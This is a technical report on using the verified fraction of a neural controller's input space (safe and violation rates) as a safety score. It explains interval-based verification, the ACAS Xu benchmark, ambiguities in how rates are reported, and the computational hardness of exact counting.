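# Verified Input Fractions as a Safety Score for Learned Control Policies

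## Learned controllers, safety properties and verified regions

A neural network can steer a robot, move a mechanical arm or issue turn advisories to an aircraft. To check such a controller, engineers can write rules for its behaviour and run a verifier, a program that tries to prove that the network obeys a rule on every input the rule covers. Often the proof succeeds for only some of those inputs, and the share of inputs with a proof can serve as a safety score for the controller. Most work on such scores concerns small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, robot navigation and robot manipulation.

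The score helps engineers compare controllers that fail the same safety check. Engineers train many of these controllers by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, usually in simulation, and adjusts the network to collect more of a numerical reward. Suppose that training produces two controllers with the same average reward, and a verifier checks both against the rule that the robot must not turn towards a nearby obstacle. Both fail because the verifier finds an input for each on which the network breaks the rule. One may break the rule in a small fraction of situations and the other in half of them, but the average reward and the verdict are the same for both.

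### Policies and safety properties

A policy is a function from what an agent observes to the action it takes, and here the function is a neural network. Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli (2021), in *Formal Verification of Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Tasks in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained one for a small wheeled robot that must reach a target without a map. The network takes twelve numbers as input, eleven laser distances and the heading of the target, and outputs a score for each of three actions: turning left, going straight and turning right. The robot takes the action with the highest score. The network has layers of units between its input and output. Each unit multiplies the values from the previous layer by weights fixed during training, adds up the results, and applies an activation function. A very common activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which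 keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0.

A trained network's arithmetic is fixed, so the same readings always give the same scores. But the readings vary continuously, so no test campaign can cover them all. Certification of earlier aircraft collision-avoidance logic included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Reluplex* that even this many cannot prove a continuous network free of faulty behaviour.

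A safety property makes a claim about all the inputs in a set. It has a precondition, the set of inputs to which it applies, and a postcondition, which the output must satisfy. Corsi and colleagues illustrate this with a drone that has four distance readings, scaled so that 1 stands for a metre or more. They suppose that someone has measured 0.07 m as the least distance at which the drone, at full speed, can still avoid an obstacle by turning the other way. The rule is then: if an obstacle lies within 0.07 m on the right and the other directions are free, never turn right. In symbols,

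if x_right ∈ [0, 0.07] and x_left, x_front, x_back ∈ (0.07, 1], then y_right < y_left,

where x stands for a distance and y for the score of an action. The precondition is a box, one interval per input. The postcondition compares two scores and does not care how large either of them is. Nor does the property mention what the drone does next or how its surroundings respond; it concerns a single decision.

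### Proving a statement about a whole box

To prove such a property, a verifier can use interval arithmetic, which computes with ranges instead of single numbers. A small network with invented weights illustrates the technique. Its inputs are the distance r to an obstacle on the right and the distance l on the left, and it has one layer of two ReLU units. The first unit computes ReLU(1 − 10r), so it is active only when the obstacle on the right is closer than 0.1. The second computes ReLU(2l − 1), which rises with the free space on the left. The score for "left" is the sum of the two units, and the score for "right" is the second unit alone.

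Consider the box where r is in [0, 0.07] and l is in [0.9, 1]. The weight on r is negative, so the largest r gives the smallest result, and 1 − 10r ranges from 0.3 to 1. Similarly, 2l − 1 ranges from 0.8 to 1. Both ranges are positive, so the ReLU does not change them. Adding them gives [1.1, 2] for "left", while "right" stays at [0.8, 1]. The highest possible score for "right", 1, is below the lowest possible score for "left", 1.1, so the network prefers "left" everywhere in the box. These few calculations cover all of the infinitely many inputs in the box. The box is therefore a verified region, which is a part of the precondition where the verifier has proved that the property holds at every point.

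The same calculation is inconclusive on a wider box. If l ranges over [0.07, 1], the lower bound of 2l − 1 is −0.86, which the ReLU raises to 0.

| Quantity | l in [0.9, 1] | l in [0.07, 1] |
|---|---|---|
| First unit, ReLU(1 − 10r) | [0.3, 1] | [0.3, 1] |
| Second unit, ReLU(2l − 1) | [0.8, 1] | [0, 1] |
| Score for "left" | [1.1, 2] | [0.3, 2] |
| Score for "right" | [0.8, 1] | [0, 1] |
| Result | property proved | intervals overlap, no conclusion |

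Yet the property does hold on the wide box. The score for "left" exceeds the score for "right" by exactly the first unit's value, which is at least 0.3 throughout the box. Interval arithmetic fails to prove this because it treats the second unit's contributions to the two scores as independent, which allows one to be 0 while the other is 1, a combination that no actual input produces.

This is known as the dependency problem, and it affects single outputs too. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a toy steering network that computes ReLU(2x + 3y) − ReLU(x + y), where x, the distance of an intruder, is in [4, 6] and y, its angle of approach, is in [1, 5]. Interval arithmetic gives an output range of [0, 22], but the true range is [6, 16]. An output of 22 would require the first unit to output 27, which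 happens only at x = 6 and y = 5, and the second to output 5, which happens only at x = 4 and y = 1. If the steering angle must not exceed 20, the network always complies, but plain interval arithmetic cannot confirm this.

Wang and colleagues proved a limit on the overestimate that shrinks in proportion to the width of the box, which is why verifiers split an inconclusive box into smaller ones and check those. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018) relies on the same fact.

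Another remedy is to carry formulas through the network for as long as possible. In the steering example both units are always active, so the verifier can subtract the formulas to get x + 2y and only then put in numbers, which yields [6, 16]. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) calls this symbolic interval propagation. It works less well on large boxes, because a unit that is active on only part of the box has no single linear formula, and the verifier must then use numbers for it. Corsi and colleagues still used plain interval propagation in their tool, ProVe. It is less precise on any one box, but a graphics processor can run it on many small boxes at once, and it works with any activation function that never decreases as its input grows.

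### Sound and complete verifiers

A sound verifier never declares a region safe when it contains a violation. Interval arithmetic is sound because the range it computes always contains the true one (Wang and colleagues prove this for ReLU networks). Its only possible error is failing to verify a region that is safe. A complete verifier, given enough time, always produces either a proof of safety or a counterexample, which is a concrete input that breaks the rule. A single pass of interval arithmetic is not complete, as the wide box showed.

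Complete verification can take a lot of computation. The method of Katz and colleagues, Reluplex, searches for an input inside the precondition whose output breaks the postcondition. Each ReLU is either active or inactive, and once every unit's state is known, only a system of linear equations and inequalities remains to be solved. But n units can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states. Reluplex therefore chooses a unit's state only when it has no easier way to proceed. This helped a great deal on realistic networks with 300 units, where the longest chain of such choices, averaged over the networks tested, never exceeded 69 for any property it settled. However, Katz and colleagues proved the verification problem NP-complete by showing how to turn any formula of a well-known hard logic problem into a network and a property, so no known algorithm is fast on every network.

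Both guarantees also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that their safeguards against rounding error do not guarantee soundness. Wang and colleagues later found that some counterexamples Reluplex reported were artefacts of rounding. Their tool, ReluVal, rounds the lower end of every interval down and the upper end up, so the computed range still contains the true one.

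Verifiers often return SAT (satisfiable) or UNSAT (unsatisfiable), terms borrowed from logic whose meanings differ between papers. For Corsi and colleagues (2021), SAT means that the network respects the property. In *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023), SAT means that the verifier has found a violation, and Katz and colleagues use the term in the same way. The meaning depends on whether the solver is asked if the property holds or if some input violates it.

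A postcondition can describe either the unsafe outputs or the desired ones. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, define it as the set of unsafe outputs, but their first worked example uses the desired condition. This report always uses the desired condition and states verdicts in plain words.

### ACAS Xu, the standard benchmark

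Much of the evidence comes from one family of neural networks, built for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that advises horizontal manoeuvres. Its developers first built the system as a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is large for certified avionics hardware. They then explored replacing the table with neural networks that need less than 3 megabytes. The networks that researchers verify are an early prototype of that replacement.

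There are 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU units and takes five inputs: the distance to the intruder, the angle to the intruder, its relative heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. It returns a score for each of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3 degrees per second. The lowest score marks the best action, the opposite of the robot's convention.

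Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. The third covers an intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and closing fast, and requires that "clear of conflict" not be the best-scoring advisory. They proved it on all 42 networks it applies to. The first property caps the score of "clear of conflict" when the intruder is distant and slow. Proving it on 41 networks took them about 110 hours of computing, and they ran out of time on the other four. A year later Wang and colleagues proved it on all 45 in about four hours, and added five new properties. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) still lists ACAS Xu instances among its benchmarks, with a verdict and running times for each. Shared networks and properties make verifiers easy to compare, but they also mean that much of what researchers know about verified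 regions comes from networks with five inputs and 300 units.

### What a yes or no leaves out

When a sound verifier proves a property on the whole precondition, that property needs no finer measure. A failure is less informative. Marzari and colleagues pointed out in 2023, in the context of model selection, that once a verifier has found a counterexample for each of two networks, its verdicts give no reason to prefer either.

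Failures are also what one should expect from the rules that engineers most naturally write. Corsi and colleagues distinguish narrow properties, which demand close knowledge of the environment, from broad behavioural ones such as "if there is an intruder close on the left, never turn left". A broad rule covers a huge range of situations, and a trained network seldom obeys it in every one. They tested six collision-avoidance models on that rule and its mirror image. All six had reached the maximum reward. The violation rate, the fraction of the precondition on which a network breaks the rule, ran from about 50 per cent in the worst model to about 5 per cent in the best. A yes/no check would have failed all of them alike. (Corsi and colleagues picked the six from a larger pool so as to span this range, so the spread does not reveal how often equal rewards hide such differences.)

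A failure may not indicate a fault. The second ACAS Xu property requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advisory when the intruder is far away and much slower. Katz and colleagues reported violations on 35 of the 36 networks they tested, and in 2023 Marzari and colleagues reported 34 failing networks. After further study, Katz and colleagues judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, so one that has just advised a turn may keep advising it for a distant aircraft. Since almost every network fails this property, for a reason its developers can accept, the verdict does little to rank the networks.

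The verdict also omits where the violations lie. Wang and colleagues fixed four of the five inputs of one ACAS Xu network and varied only the distance to the intruder, from 400 to 10,000 feet. They tested whether the network always advised a strong right turn. It did not, but by repeatedly splitting the range into smaller pieces, ReluVal proved that the rule held from 400 to about 6,402 feet and located all the violations at greater distances. The verified portion is about 62.5 per cent of the range, which this literature calls the safe rate.

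## Safe rate, violation rate and the undecided remainder

The safe rate is the volume of the regions that a verifier has proved safe, divided by the volume of the precondition. The violation rate is the volume of the inputs that break the property, divided by the same total. With one varying input, as in the ReluVal example, volume is length. With several inputs, the volume of a box is the product of the widths of its intervals.

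The safe rate and the violation rate often do not add up to 100 per cent, because a verifier may leave some regions where it has proved neither safety nor violation. Researchers at the University of Verona defined the rates three times between 2020 and 2023, and the definitions treat these regions differently.

### Three definitions

The rates first appeared as a description in words. Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli (2020), in *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification*, defined the violation rate as the percentage of the input area that causes a violation, and the safe rate as the percentage that respects the property. They cut the precondition A into smaller boxes, label each box and add up the sizes. If A₁, …, Aₖ are the boxes labelled as violating, then

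violation rate = (|A₁| + … + |Aₖ|) / |A|,

where the bars stand for volume. The safe rate has the same form, with the boxes labelled safe. (For several properties they take the average.)

Corsi and colleagues based these labels on sampling, not proofs. To find the range of outputs over a box, they ran the network on points sampled from it and took the smallest and largest results. In one comparison, the true output range was 0.0091 wide, as estimated from ten million samples. Twenty samples gave a range 0.0063 wide, while Neurify, a formal verifier, gave one 11 wide. Neurify's range is too loose to be useful on a box of that size, but it contains every output. The sampled range can miss the outputs that break the rule, so a box labelled safe may contain violations. The first published safe rates were therefore estimates, although on three ACAS Xu properties they came within 1 per cent of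 Neurify's.

A year later Corsi and colleagues replaced the sampling with interval propagation in ProVe and wrote the rates as formulas. Let X be the precondition, f the network, Y the set of outputs that the postcondition allows, and Γ(A, f) the estimated set of outputs over a region A. Definition 4.1 gives the violation rate as

v = |X_UNSAT| / |X|, where Γ(X_UNSAT, f) ∩ Y = ∅,

and Definition 4.2 gives the safe rate as

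s = |X_SAT| / |X|, where Γ(X_SAT, f) ⊆ Y.

Over X_UNSAT, none of the outputs is allowed. Over X_SAT, all of them are. (Taken literally, any subset with the right outputs would qualify, even the empty one, so the sensible reading is the union of all boxes with the same label.)

The safe and violation rates can sum to less than 1 because ProVe estimates output ranges for whole boxes of inputs, and these estimates are usually too wide. A box whose estimated range lies partly inside Y and partly outside belongs to neither X_SAT nor X_UNSAT. If each input's exact output were computed separately, it would lie either inside Y or outside it, so every input would belong to one of the two sets and the rates would sum to 1.

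The 2023 definitions leave the verifier out altogether. Marzari and colleagues assume that the inputs form a finite grid, for instance all numbers with two decimals, and count them. In the notation used above, their Definition 3 is

VR = |{x ∈ X : f(x) ∉ Y}| / |X|

and their Definition 4 is

SR = |{x ∈ X : f(x) ∈ Y}| / |X|,

where the bars now stand for a number of inputs. (The original states the unsafe outputs instead.) Their worked example has two inputs between 0 and 1. Two decimals allow 101 values for each, which makes 10,201 inputs. Of these, 8,951 break the property, a violation rate of 87.7 per cent.

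The 2021 and 2023 papers use the same names for different quantities. The 2023 rates measure how the network behaves. Every input on the grid either violates the property or satisfies it, so the violation rate (VR) and safe rate (SR) sum to 1 for any network. The 2021 rates measure what a verifier has proved, so they need not sum to 1.

### Three parts of the precondition

Besides a proof of safety and an inconclusive overlap, a comparison of two output ranges can have a third result. Suppose the rule is that "left" must outscore "right". If "left" ranges over [0.2, 0.6] and "right" over [0.7, 1.5], the network breaks the rule at every input in the box. The precondition therefore splits into a part proved safe, a part proved violating and an undecided remainder. Writing u for the share of the remainder,

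s + v + u = 1,

and the safe and violation rates sum to 100 per cent only when u is 0.

Some undecided boxes contain both safe and violating inputs. Others are safe throughout, but the verifier's ranges are too loose to show it, as happened on the wide box of the toy network in the previous section. The overlap alone does not distinguish these cases. Finding a counterexample in an undecided box shows that some of the box is unsafe, but not how much.

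What does follow is a pair of limits on the true violation rate:

v ≤ VR ≤ v + u = 1 − s.

Suppose a verifier proves 90 per cent of a precondition safe and 4 per cent violating, and leaves 6 per cent undecided. The true violation rate is then between 4 per cent, if the undecided part is entirely safe, and 10 per cent, if it is entirely violating.

This range can be too wide to show which of two controllers is safer. Suppose a second controller is proved safe on 92 per cent of inputs, proved violating on 7 per cent and undecided on 1 per cent, so that its true violation rate lies between 7 and 8 per cent. It has a higher proved safe rate than the first controller, but also a higher proved violation rate. Which controller breaks the rule less often over the precondition depends on how much of the first controller's undecided 6 per cent is violating.

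### Where papers put the undecided part

The same verification run can produce four different headline figures:

| Published figure | Where the undecided 6% goes | Value in the example | Relation to the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation rate from boxes proved violating | with the safe part | 4% | at or below it |
| Violation rate from everything not proved safe | with the violating part | 10% | at or above it |
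| Safe rate from boxes proved safe | with the violating part | 90% | at or below it |
| Safe rate as 100% minus proved violations | with the safe part | 96% | at or above it |

Under the 2021 definition, the violation rate v is the figure in the first row, so it can underestimate the violating volume but cannot overestimate it. Corsi and colleagues call it "an overestimation" because they are comparing it with the probability that the property fails in a real execution, which depends on how often the robot meets the violating inputs.

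Later descriptions of the same tool point towards the second row. In *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) describe ProVe as a tool for over-approximating the unsafe region and say it adds up the subdomains "which include violating inputs". A box that includes one violating input may be safe almost everywhere else, so a sum over such boxes can exceed the true violation rate. Marzari and colleagues warn in a footnote that their exact counting method can also over-approximate if its verifier is incomplete.

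The discretisation step, ε, explains part of the confusion. ProVe keeps splitting an inconclusive box until it reaches a result or the box is as small as ε allows. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi's doctoral thesis (2023), describes the tool as sound but not complete in its basic form, but says it can give a "discretized but complete answer" if ε is coarse enough for the computer to work through every smallest box. At that size a box is a single grid point and its output ranges have no width, so the verifier can compare the scores directly and no grid point stays undecided.

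The grid omits some inputs. When the midpoint of an interval falls between two grid values, ProVe rounds it down for one half and up for the other. With a grid step ε of 0.1, the interval [0, 0.5] becomes [0, 0.2] and [0.3, 0.5], and an input of 0.25 is in neither. ProVe leaves such inputs out of the calculation instead of counting them as undecided. This is harmless if the sensor can only report multiples of ε. For this reason, Corsi and colleagues set ε to the precision of the laser scanner for their wheeled robot. For a mechanical arm, they set it to the size of one joint movement, 2 degrees. If a network's inputs varied continuously, an undecided remainder of zero would be a weaker result, because the calculation would leave out some possible inputs.

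The fourth row of the table is the most hazardous because it presents unproved inputs as safe. The 2021 paper defines the safe rate as the share of inputs proved safe, but its results section introduces the plotted safe rate as 1 − v, where v is the violation rate. The two are equal if no inputs are undecided. Otherwise, 1 − v exceeds the proved share by u, the undecided share.

A reader given a single published rate should therefore ask how large the undecided part was and whether the rate counts it as safe or unsafe. If nothing was undecided, the reader should ask for the grid step and whether real inputs can fall between the grid values. The reader should also check whether the labels came from a sound verifier, since the 2020 labels did not. Publishing both limits avoids most of these questions. Marzari and colleagues give a range, for example 2.35 to 5.22 per cent for one ACAS Xu network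 on the second property. The width of their range comes from a randomised method that is right with at least 99 per cent confidence, not from undecided boxes.

### What the denominator depends on

An engineer can change the violation rate by moving an edge of the box, without changing the network. Suppose the drone rule applies when an obstacle is within 0.07 m on the right, and the network violates it exactly when the obstacle is closer than 0.007 m. The violation rate is 10 per cent. If the engineer extends the rule to obstacles within 0.14 m and the network satisfies it everywhere in the added part, the rate falls to 5 per cent, although the drone is no safer. A report should therefore state the box with the rate, and two networks can be compared only on the same box.

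The rate is undefined when the box has zero volume. For example, one rule for the mechanical arm in the 2020 paper is that when a joint is at its limit, the arm must not rotate it further. The precondition fixes that joint's angle at exactly 1 and lets the other eight inputs range between 0 and 1, so the product of the nine widths is 0. The rate can then be defined only over the eight inputs that vary, or by counting grid points.

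The rate also changes when inputs are rescaled in a way that stretches some parts of their range more than others. Converting metres to feet leaves the rate the same because it multiplies both volumes by the same factor. In the drone example, a reading of 1 stands for any distance of a metre or more, so all those distances become a single value with no width. When a drone has free space on all sides, its readings are all 1. This is a single corner of the input space and adds nothing to the volume, however much time the drone spends there.

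In other cases someone has to choose the scale. CartPole is a standard exercise in which a moving cart must keep a pole upright. Its documentation sets no limit on the speed of the cart or the pole, yet the properties that Corsi and colleagues wrote in 2020 restrict the cart's velocity to [0.4, 0.6] on a scale from 0 to 1. An unlimited range must be cut off or compressed to fit such a scale, and that choice determines how much of the volume goes to speeds the cart actually reaches.

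Even the choice of coordinates has this effect. The ACAS Xu networks take the intruder's distance and angle as inputs. In those coordinates, the ring from 0 to 1,000 feet around the aircraft has the same volume as the ring from 9,000 to 10,000 feet. On a map, the outer ring has 19 times the area. If a network took two map coordinates as inputs instead, violations at close range would count for far less in its violation rate, even if it issued the same advisories in the same situations.

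When the violation rate is calculated by counting grid points, it depends on the discretisation step. Suppose a network with one input between 0 and 1 breaks its rule from 0 up to and including 0.5, so the true violation rate is 50 per cent. With a step of 0.1, 6 of the 11 grid points are violations, which gives a rate of 54.5 per cent. With a step of 0.01, 51 of the 101 points are violations, which gives 50.5 per cent. A finer grid reduces the error but has more points to check.

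Marzari and colleagues measured this trade-off with their randomised method on the second ACAS Xu property. With inputs rounded to one decimal, the method took about 213 minutes and gave ranges for the violation rate about 65 percentage points wide. Rounding to three decimals took 242 minutes and narrowed the ranges to 2.8 points. Rounding to five took 315 minutes and narrowed them only slightly more, to 2.2 points.

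A raw count is even more sensitive to the grid than a rate is. For the network with the 2.35 per cent lower limit, the same paper reports at least 23,547 violation points at three decimals. That is 2.35 per cent of a grid with 1,001 values on each of two axes, but the network has five inputs. At the same rate, a grid over all five would contain far more violation points.

### Related measures

The Adversarial Rate of Corsi and colleagues (2024) has the same formula as the violation rate:

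AR = 100% × |{x ∈ X : f(x) ∉ Y}| / |X|.

The 2024 paper uses the rate differently, to map where adversarial inputs lie. These are slightly altered inputs that make a network choose a wrong action. The paper computes the rate separately for many small regions. Its main test is Jumping World, a grid on which an agent must reach a target without stepping into an obstacle. The agent's reading of its own position is off by up to half a cell in each direction, and the verified region covers exactly that noise. The rule is that the agent never moves towards an obstacle its sensors have detected.

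Even if violating inputs fill only a small share of the input volume, they can raise the collision rate substantially when the robot gets near them. Corsi and colleagues started with 25 trained networks that had not collided once in 500 test episodes each, about 120,000 actions per network. The networks' Adversarial Rates were between 0.05 and 0.09 per cent. When the agents started near the violating inputs, their collision rates were 1.1 to 2.1 per cent. The effect was larger for a robot that navigates without a map. Its Adversarial Rates ran from 0.8 to 2.8 per cent, and its collision rate rose from 1 or 2 per cent in ordinary tests to between 17 and 23 per cent near the violating inputs.

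The locations of the violations did not carry over from one network to another. Networks trained with identical settings but different random starting weights had violations in different cells of the grid, and the violations also moved between snapshots of a single training run. On the navigation task, Corsi and colleagues also started four networks near the violating inputs of a fifth, and the collision rates of the four stayed between 1 and 3 per cent.

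The evidence for the paper's advice to prefer small networks is weaker. The average Adversarial Rate rose from 0.09 to 0.20 per cent in Jumping World and from 1.69 to 4.59 per cent in navigation as networks grew from two layers of 32 units to six layers of 256. Each average covers only four networks, and for the smallest navigation networks the spread was 1.35 points around 1.69, so only the largest size clearly differs from the others. Undecided boxes could also contribute to the increase, because interval ranges tend to widen with every layer and a deeper network therefore leaves more boxes undecided. If these count as unsafe, the rate rises even when the network behaves no worse. Corsi and colleagues rechecked every estimate below 1 per cent with a more rigorous analysis, which covers the Jumping World averages, but the navigation averages are above that threshold.

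Certified accuracy comes from research on image classifiers and uses a test set in place of a volume. For N test examples xᵢ with correct labels yᵢ, and a permitted alteration of size δ,

CA(δ) = |{i : a verifier proves f(x) = yᵢ for all x with ‖x − xᵢ‖ ≤ δ}| / N.

Certified accuracy counts each example once, regardless of the volume of input space around it, so it depends on the data collected and does not cover inputs far from any example. It can also leave some examples undecided. If a verifier certifies 700 of 1,000 images and the classifier is wrong on 220, either on the original image or on an altered version that an attacker found, the other 80 are undecided. Certified accuracy is then 70 per cent, and the true share of images on which the classifier is correct under every permitted alteration is between 70 and 78 per cent. By convention, undecided images count against the classifier,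 as undecided boxes do in a proved safe rate.

Neuron coverage involves no proof. Software testers have long measured which share of a program's lines their tests execute, and neuron coverage transfers the idea to networks. For a set of tests T and a threshold t,

NC(T) = |{units whose output exceeds t on at least one test in T}| / |{all units}|.

High coverage guarantees little, as the toy network of the previous section shows. In a single test with the obstacle at r = 0.05 and free space of l = 0.95, its two ReLU units output 0.5 and 0.9. Both exceed a threshold of 0, so coverage is 100 per cent after checking one of infinitely many inputs.

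## Computing the fraction by splitting the input space

To compute a safe rate, a program has to establish where in the precondition the property holds and add up the volume. ProVe, the 2021 tool of Corsi and colleagues, does this with boxes. It takes a trained network, a property and a smallest step ε, starts with the whole precondition as one undecided box, and repeats these steps:

1. Cut every undecided box in half along one input.
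2. Compute the output ranges on each half with interval arithmetic.
3. Compare the ranges with the postcondition and label each half safe, violating or undecided.
4. Add the volumes of the safe and violating boxes to their totals and take these boxes off the list.
5. Go back to step 1 with the boxes that remain.

The loop ends when the list is empty, which happens at the latest when every remaining box has shrunk to a single grid point. Cutting helps well before then. In a two-input example from Corsi and colleagues, a single cut narrows the estimated output range from [6, 56] to [8, 54].

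ProVe stores each box as one row of a matrix, with two columns per input for the ends of its interval. It then splits every box on the list with a single matrix multiplication, which graphics processors do quickly.

### A worked example on the unit square

Suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and one output, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). Outputs above 0.5 are unsafe. The output exceeds 0.5 exactly when x₁ + x₂ > 1.5. The inputs that satisfy this condition form a triangle in the top right corner of the unit square. Its two short sides are 0.5 long, so its area is 0.125. The true violation rate is 12.5 per cent, and the true safe rate is 87.5 per cent.

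On the whole square the output ranges from 0 to 1, so the whole square is undecided. Halving the range of each input gives four boxes of side 0.5. In the bottom left box, x₁ + x₂ − 1 is never positive, so the output is always 0. In the top left and bottom right boxes, x₁ + x₂ − 1 lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so the output is at most 0.5. These three boxes are safe. In the top right box the output still ranges from 0 to 1, so 25 per cent of the square is undecided.

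The next round cuts only this top right box into four pieces. The piece nearest the centre of the square has outputs from 0 to 0.5 and is safe. The one in the far corner has outputs from 0.5 to 1 and is violating, except at a single boundary point, which has no area. The other two have outputs from 0.25 to 0.75 and stay undecided. The following round splits each of these two into one safe piece, one violating piece and two undecided ones.

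| Side of the smallest boxes | Undecided boxes | Proved safe | Proved violating | Undecided share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| 0.25 | 2 | 81.25% | 6.25% | 12.5% |
| 0.125 | 4 | 84.375% | 9.375% | 6.25% |
| True values | | 87.5% | 12.5% | 0% |

From then on, every round halves the undecided share and doubles the number of undecided boxes, which line the sloping edge of the triangle. The undecided share falls below 0.1 per cent in the ninth round, when 256 undecided boxes remain. Cutting alone never reduces it to zero, because no finite set of upright boxes fits a sloping edge exactly.

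Interval arithmetic is exact here because each input appears only once in the formula, so every undecided box contains both safe and violating inputs. In a larger network, the computed ranges would be wider than the true ones, and some boxes that are entirely safe or entirely violating would also remain undecided.

### Why the cost grows with the number of inputs

Halving a box along each of its n inputs produces 2ⁿ pieces, which is 4 pieces for two inputs, 32 for five and 4,096 for twelve.

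If we add inputs to the example that don't affect the output and cut them like the others, the undecided share at side 0.125 stays at 6.25 per cent, but the number of undecided boxes grows. It rises from 4 with two inputs to 2,048 with five, as in ACAS Xu, and about 4.3 billion with twelve, as in the wheeled robot. A smaller ε makes this worse, because halving the step adds one more cut for every input.

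Some of this work is avoidable if the program chooses well which input to cut. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, describe how a current verifier does it. On each box, alpha-beta-CROWN computes a linear formula that never exceeds the quantity F that has to stay positive:

F(x) ≥ a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ + b.

If the lowest value of the formula on the box is above 0, the box is safe. If not, the verifier cuts the input with the largest product of |aᵢ| and interval width, since that input contributes most to the range of the formula's values. Inputs without influence have a coefficient of 0, so in the example the verifier would never cut them, and twelve inputs would take no more computation than two. Li and colleagues usually prefer this rule to cutting the longest side, although they note that it does not always help. When every input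 matters, the computation grows with the number of inputs no matter which one the verifier cuts.

A graphics processor can run alpha-beta-CROWN on tens of thousands of boxes at once, but the tool returns a verdict rather than a volume. It searches for a counterexample before splitting anything and stops if it finds one, whereas measuring a violation rate would require it to continue. If it reaches its time limit first, the result is inconclusive, however much of the precondition it has already proved safe. To get a safe rate from such a run, an engineer would have to add up the volumes of the proved boxes, as ProVe does.

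Plain splitting is practical with five inputs. Corsi and colleagues timed ProVe on the 15 ACAS Xu properties against Neurify, a symbolic verifier from 2018. The average times per property total 1,163 seconds for ProVe and 25,527 for Neurify, a ratio of about 22. Most of the difference comes from the second property, which took Neurify 19,352 seconds and ProVe 340. Without it, ProVe is about 7.5 times as fast. ProVe was no faster on four of the properties, and on the eleventh it took 5.8 seconds to Neurify's 0.5 because it must first load its data onto the graphics processor. The comparison also partly reflects hardware, since Corsi and colleagues argue that symbolic methods are hard to run in parallel.

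These timings are now mainly of historical interest. In the benchmarks of the 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues, many verifiers perform similarly on ACAS Xu but differ more on properties of other reinforcement-learning policies. On those properties, tools that propagate linear bounds, including alpha-beta-CROWN, do better than exact solvers as the number of properties grows.

### Counting violations exactly

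The exact counting algorithm that Marzari and colleagues published in 2023 avoids loose output ranges by using a sound and complete verifier in place of interval arithmetic. It runs the verifier twice on each box, with the property and with its negation:

- If no input in the box breaks the property, the whole box is safe.
- If no input in the box satisfies the property, the whole box is violating.
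- If the verifier finds an input of each kind, the algorithm cuts the box in half and repeats the procedure on both halves.

The two searches cannot both fail on the same box, because every input either violates the property or satisfies it. The algorithm splits only boxes that contain both kinds of input. On a finite grid the splitting ends, and adding up the inputs in the violating boxes gives the exact number of violations.

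Marzari and colleagues used this method to obtain the 87.7 per cent (8,951 of 10,201 grid points) in the previous section's example. The network in that example must never produce a negative output. The input (1, 0) yields −5, which violates the property, but other inputs satisfy it, so the algorithm starts splitting the input space.

Each of the many verifier runs can itself be slow. Marzari and colleagues tested the algorithm on networks with two hidden layers of 32 units. It took between 196 and 234 minutes with two inputs, and had not finished after 24 hours with five or ten inputs. It also had not finished after 24 hours on the ACAS Xu networks.

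Even the two-input result has limited practical use, because a grid with three decimals has only about a million points, and an ordinary computer can run such a small network on all of them in seconds. With five inputs, the same grid has about 10¹⁵ points, so trying them all is also impractical.

### Counting is #P-complete

A better algorithm might be faster on many networks, but probably not on all of them, because counting violating inputs is #P-complete, as Marzari and colleagues proved. NP is the class of yes/no problems for which a proposed solution is easy to check, such as whether a network has a violating input. #P contains the matching counting problems, such as how many violating inputs the network has. A fast algorithm for a #P-complete problem would yield a fast algorithm for every problem in #P.

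The proof turns a logic formula into a network. The formula is a list of clauses, each of which joins three conditions by "or", for example "A or B or not C", and all the clauses must hold together. The network represents true as 1 and false as 0, and three constructions are enough:

- "Not x" becomes 1 − x.
- A clause with conditions q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃). This equals 1 if at least one condition is true and 0 if none is.
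- The output is the sum over all m clauses, which equals m only when every clause holds.

Now let the property forbid the output m. The violating inputs are then exactly the assignments of true and false that satisfy the formula. Counting the violations therefore means counting the satisfying assignments, a problem that Leslie Valiant proved #P-complete in 1979. Before this counting proof, Katz and colleagues used the same construction to show that finding a single violation is NP-complete. The counting proof adds the observation that violations and satisfying assignments match one to one. It assumes for simplicity that every input is either 0 or 1.

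A count also answers the yes/no question, since a count of zero means the property holds. A fast counting algorithm would therefore solve every problem in NP quickly, which most computer scientists doubt is possible. Better verifiers and faster hardware can make exact counting feasible for larger networks, but it will probably remain infeasible for some networks of moderate size.

The theorem applies to exact counts in the worst case, so it does not rule out methods with weaker guarantees. CountingProVe and ε-ProVe use random samples and accept a small probability of error. Other methods give proven bounds on the violating share instead of its exact value.

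### Enclosing and filling the unsafe set

The preimage of a set of outputs is the set of all inputs that lead to those outputs. For a safety property, the preimage of the forbidden outputs is the set of violating inputs. A program can find an upper limit on the violation rate by enclosing this set in a larger region of known volume, which also proves that every input outside the region is safe. It can find a lower limit by filling part of the set with regions of known volume.

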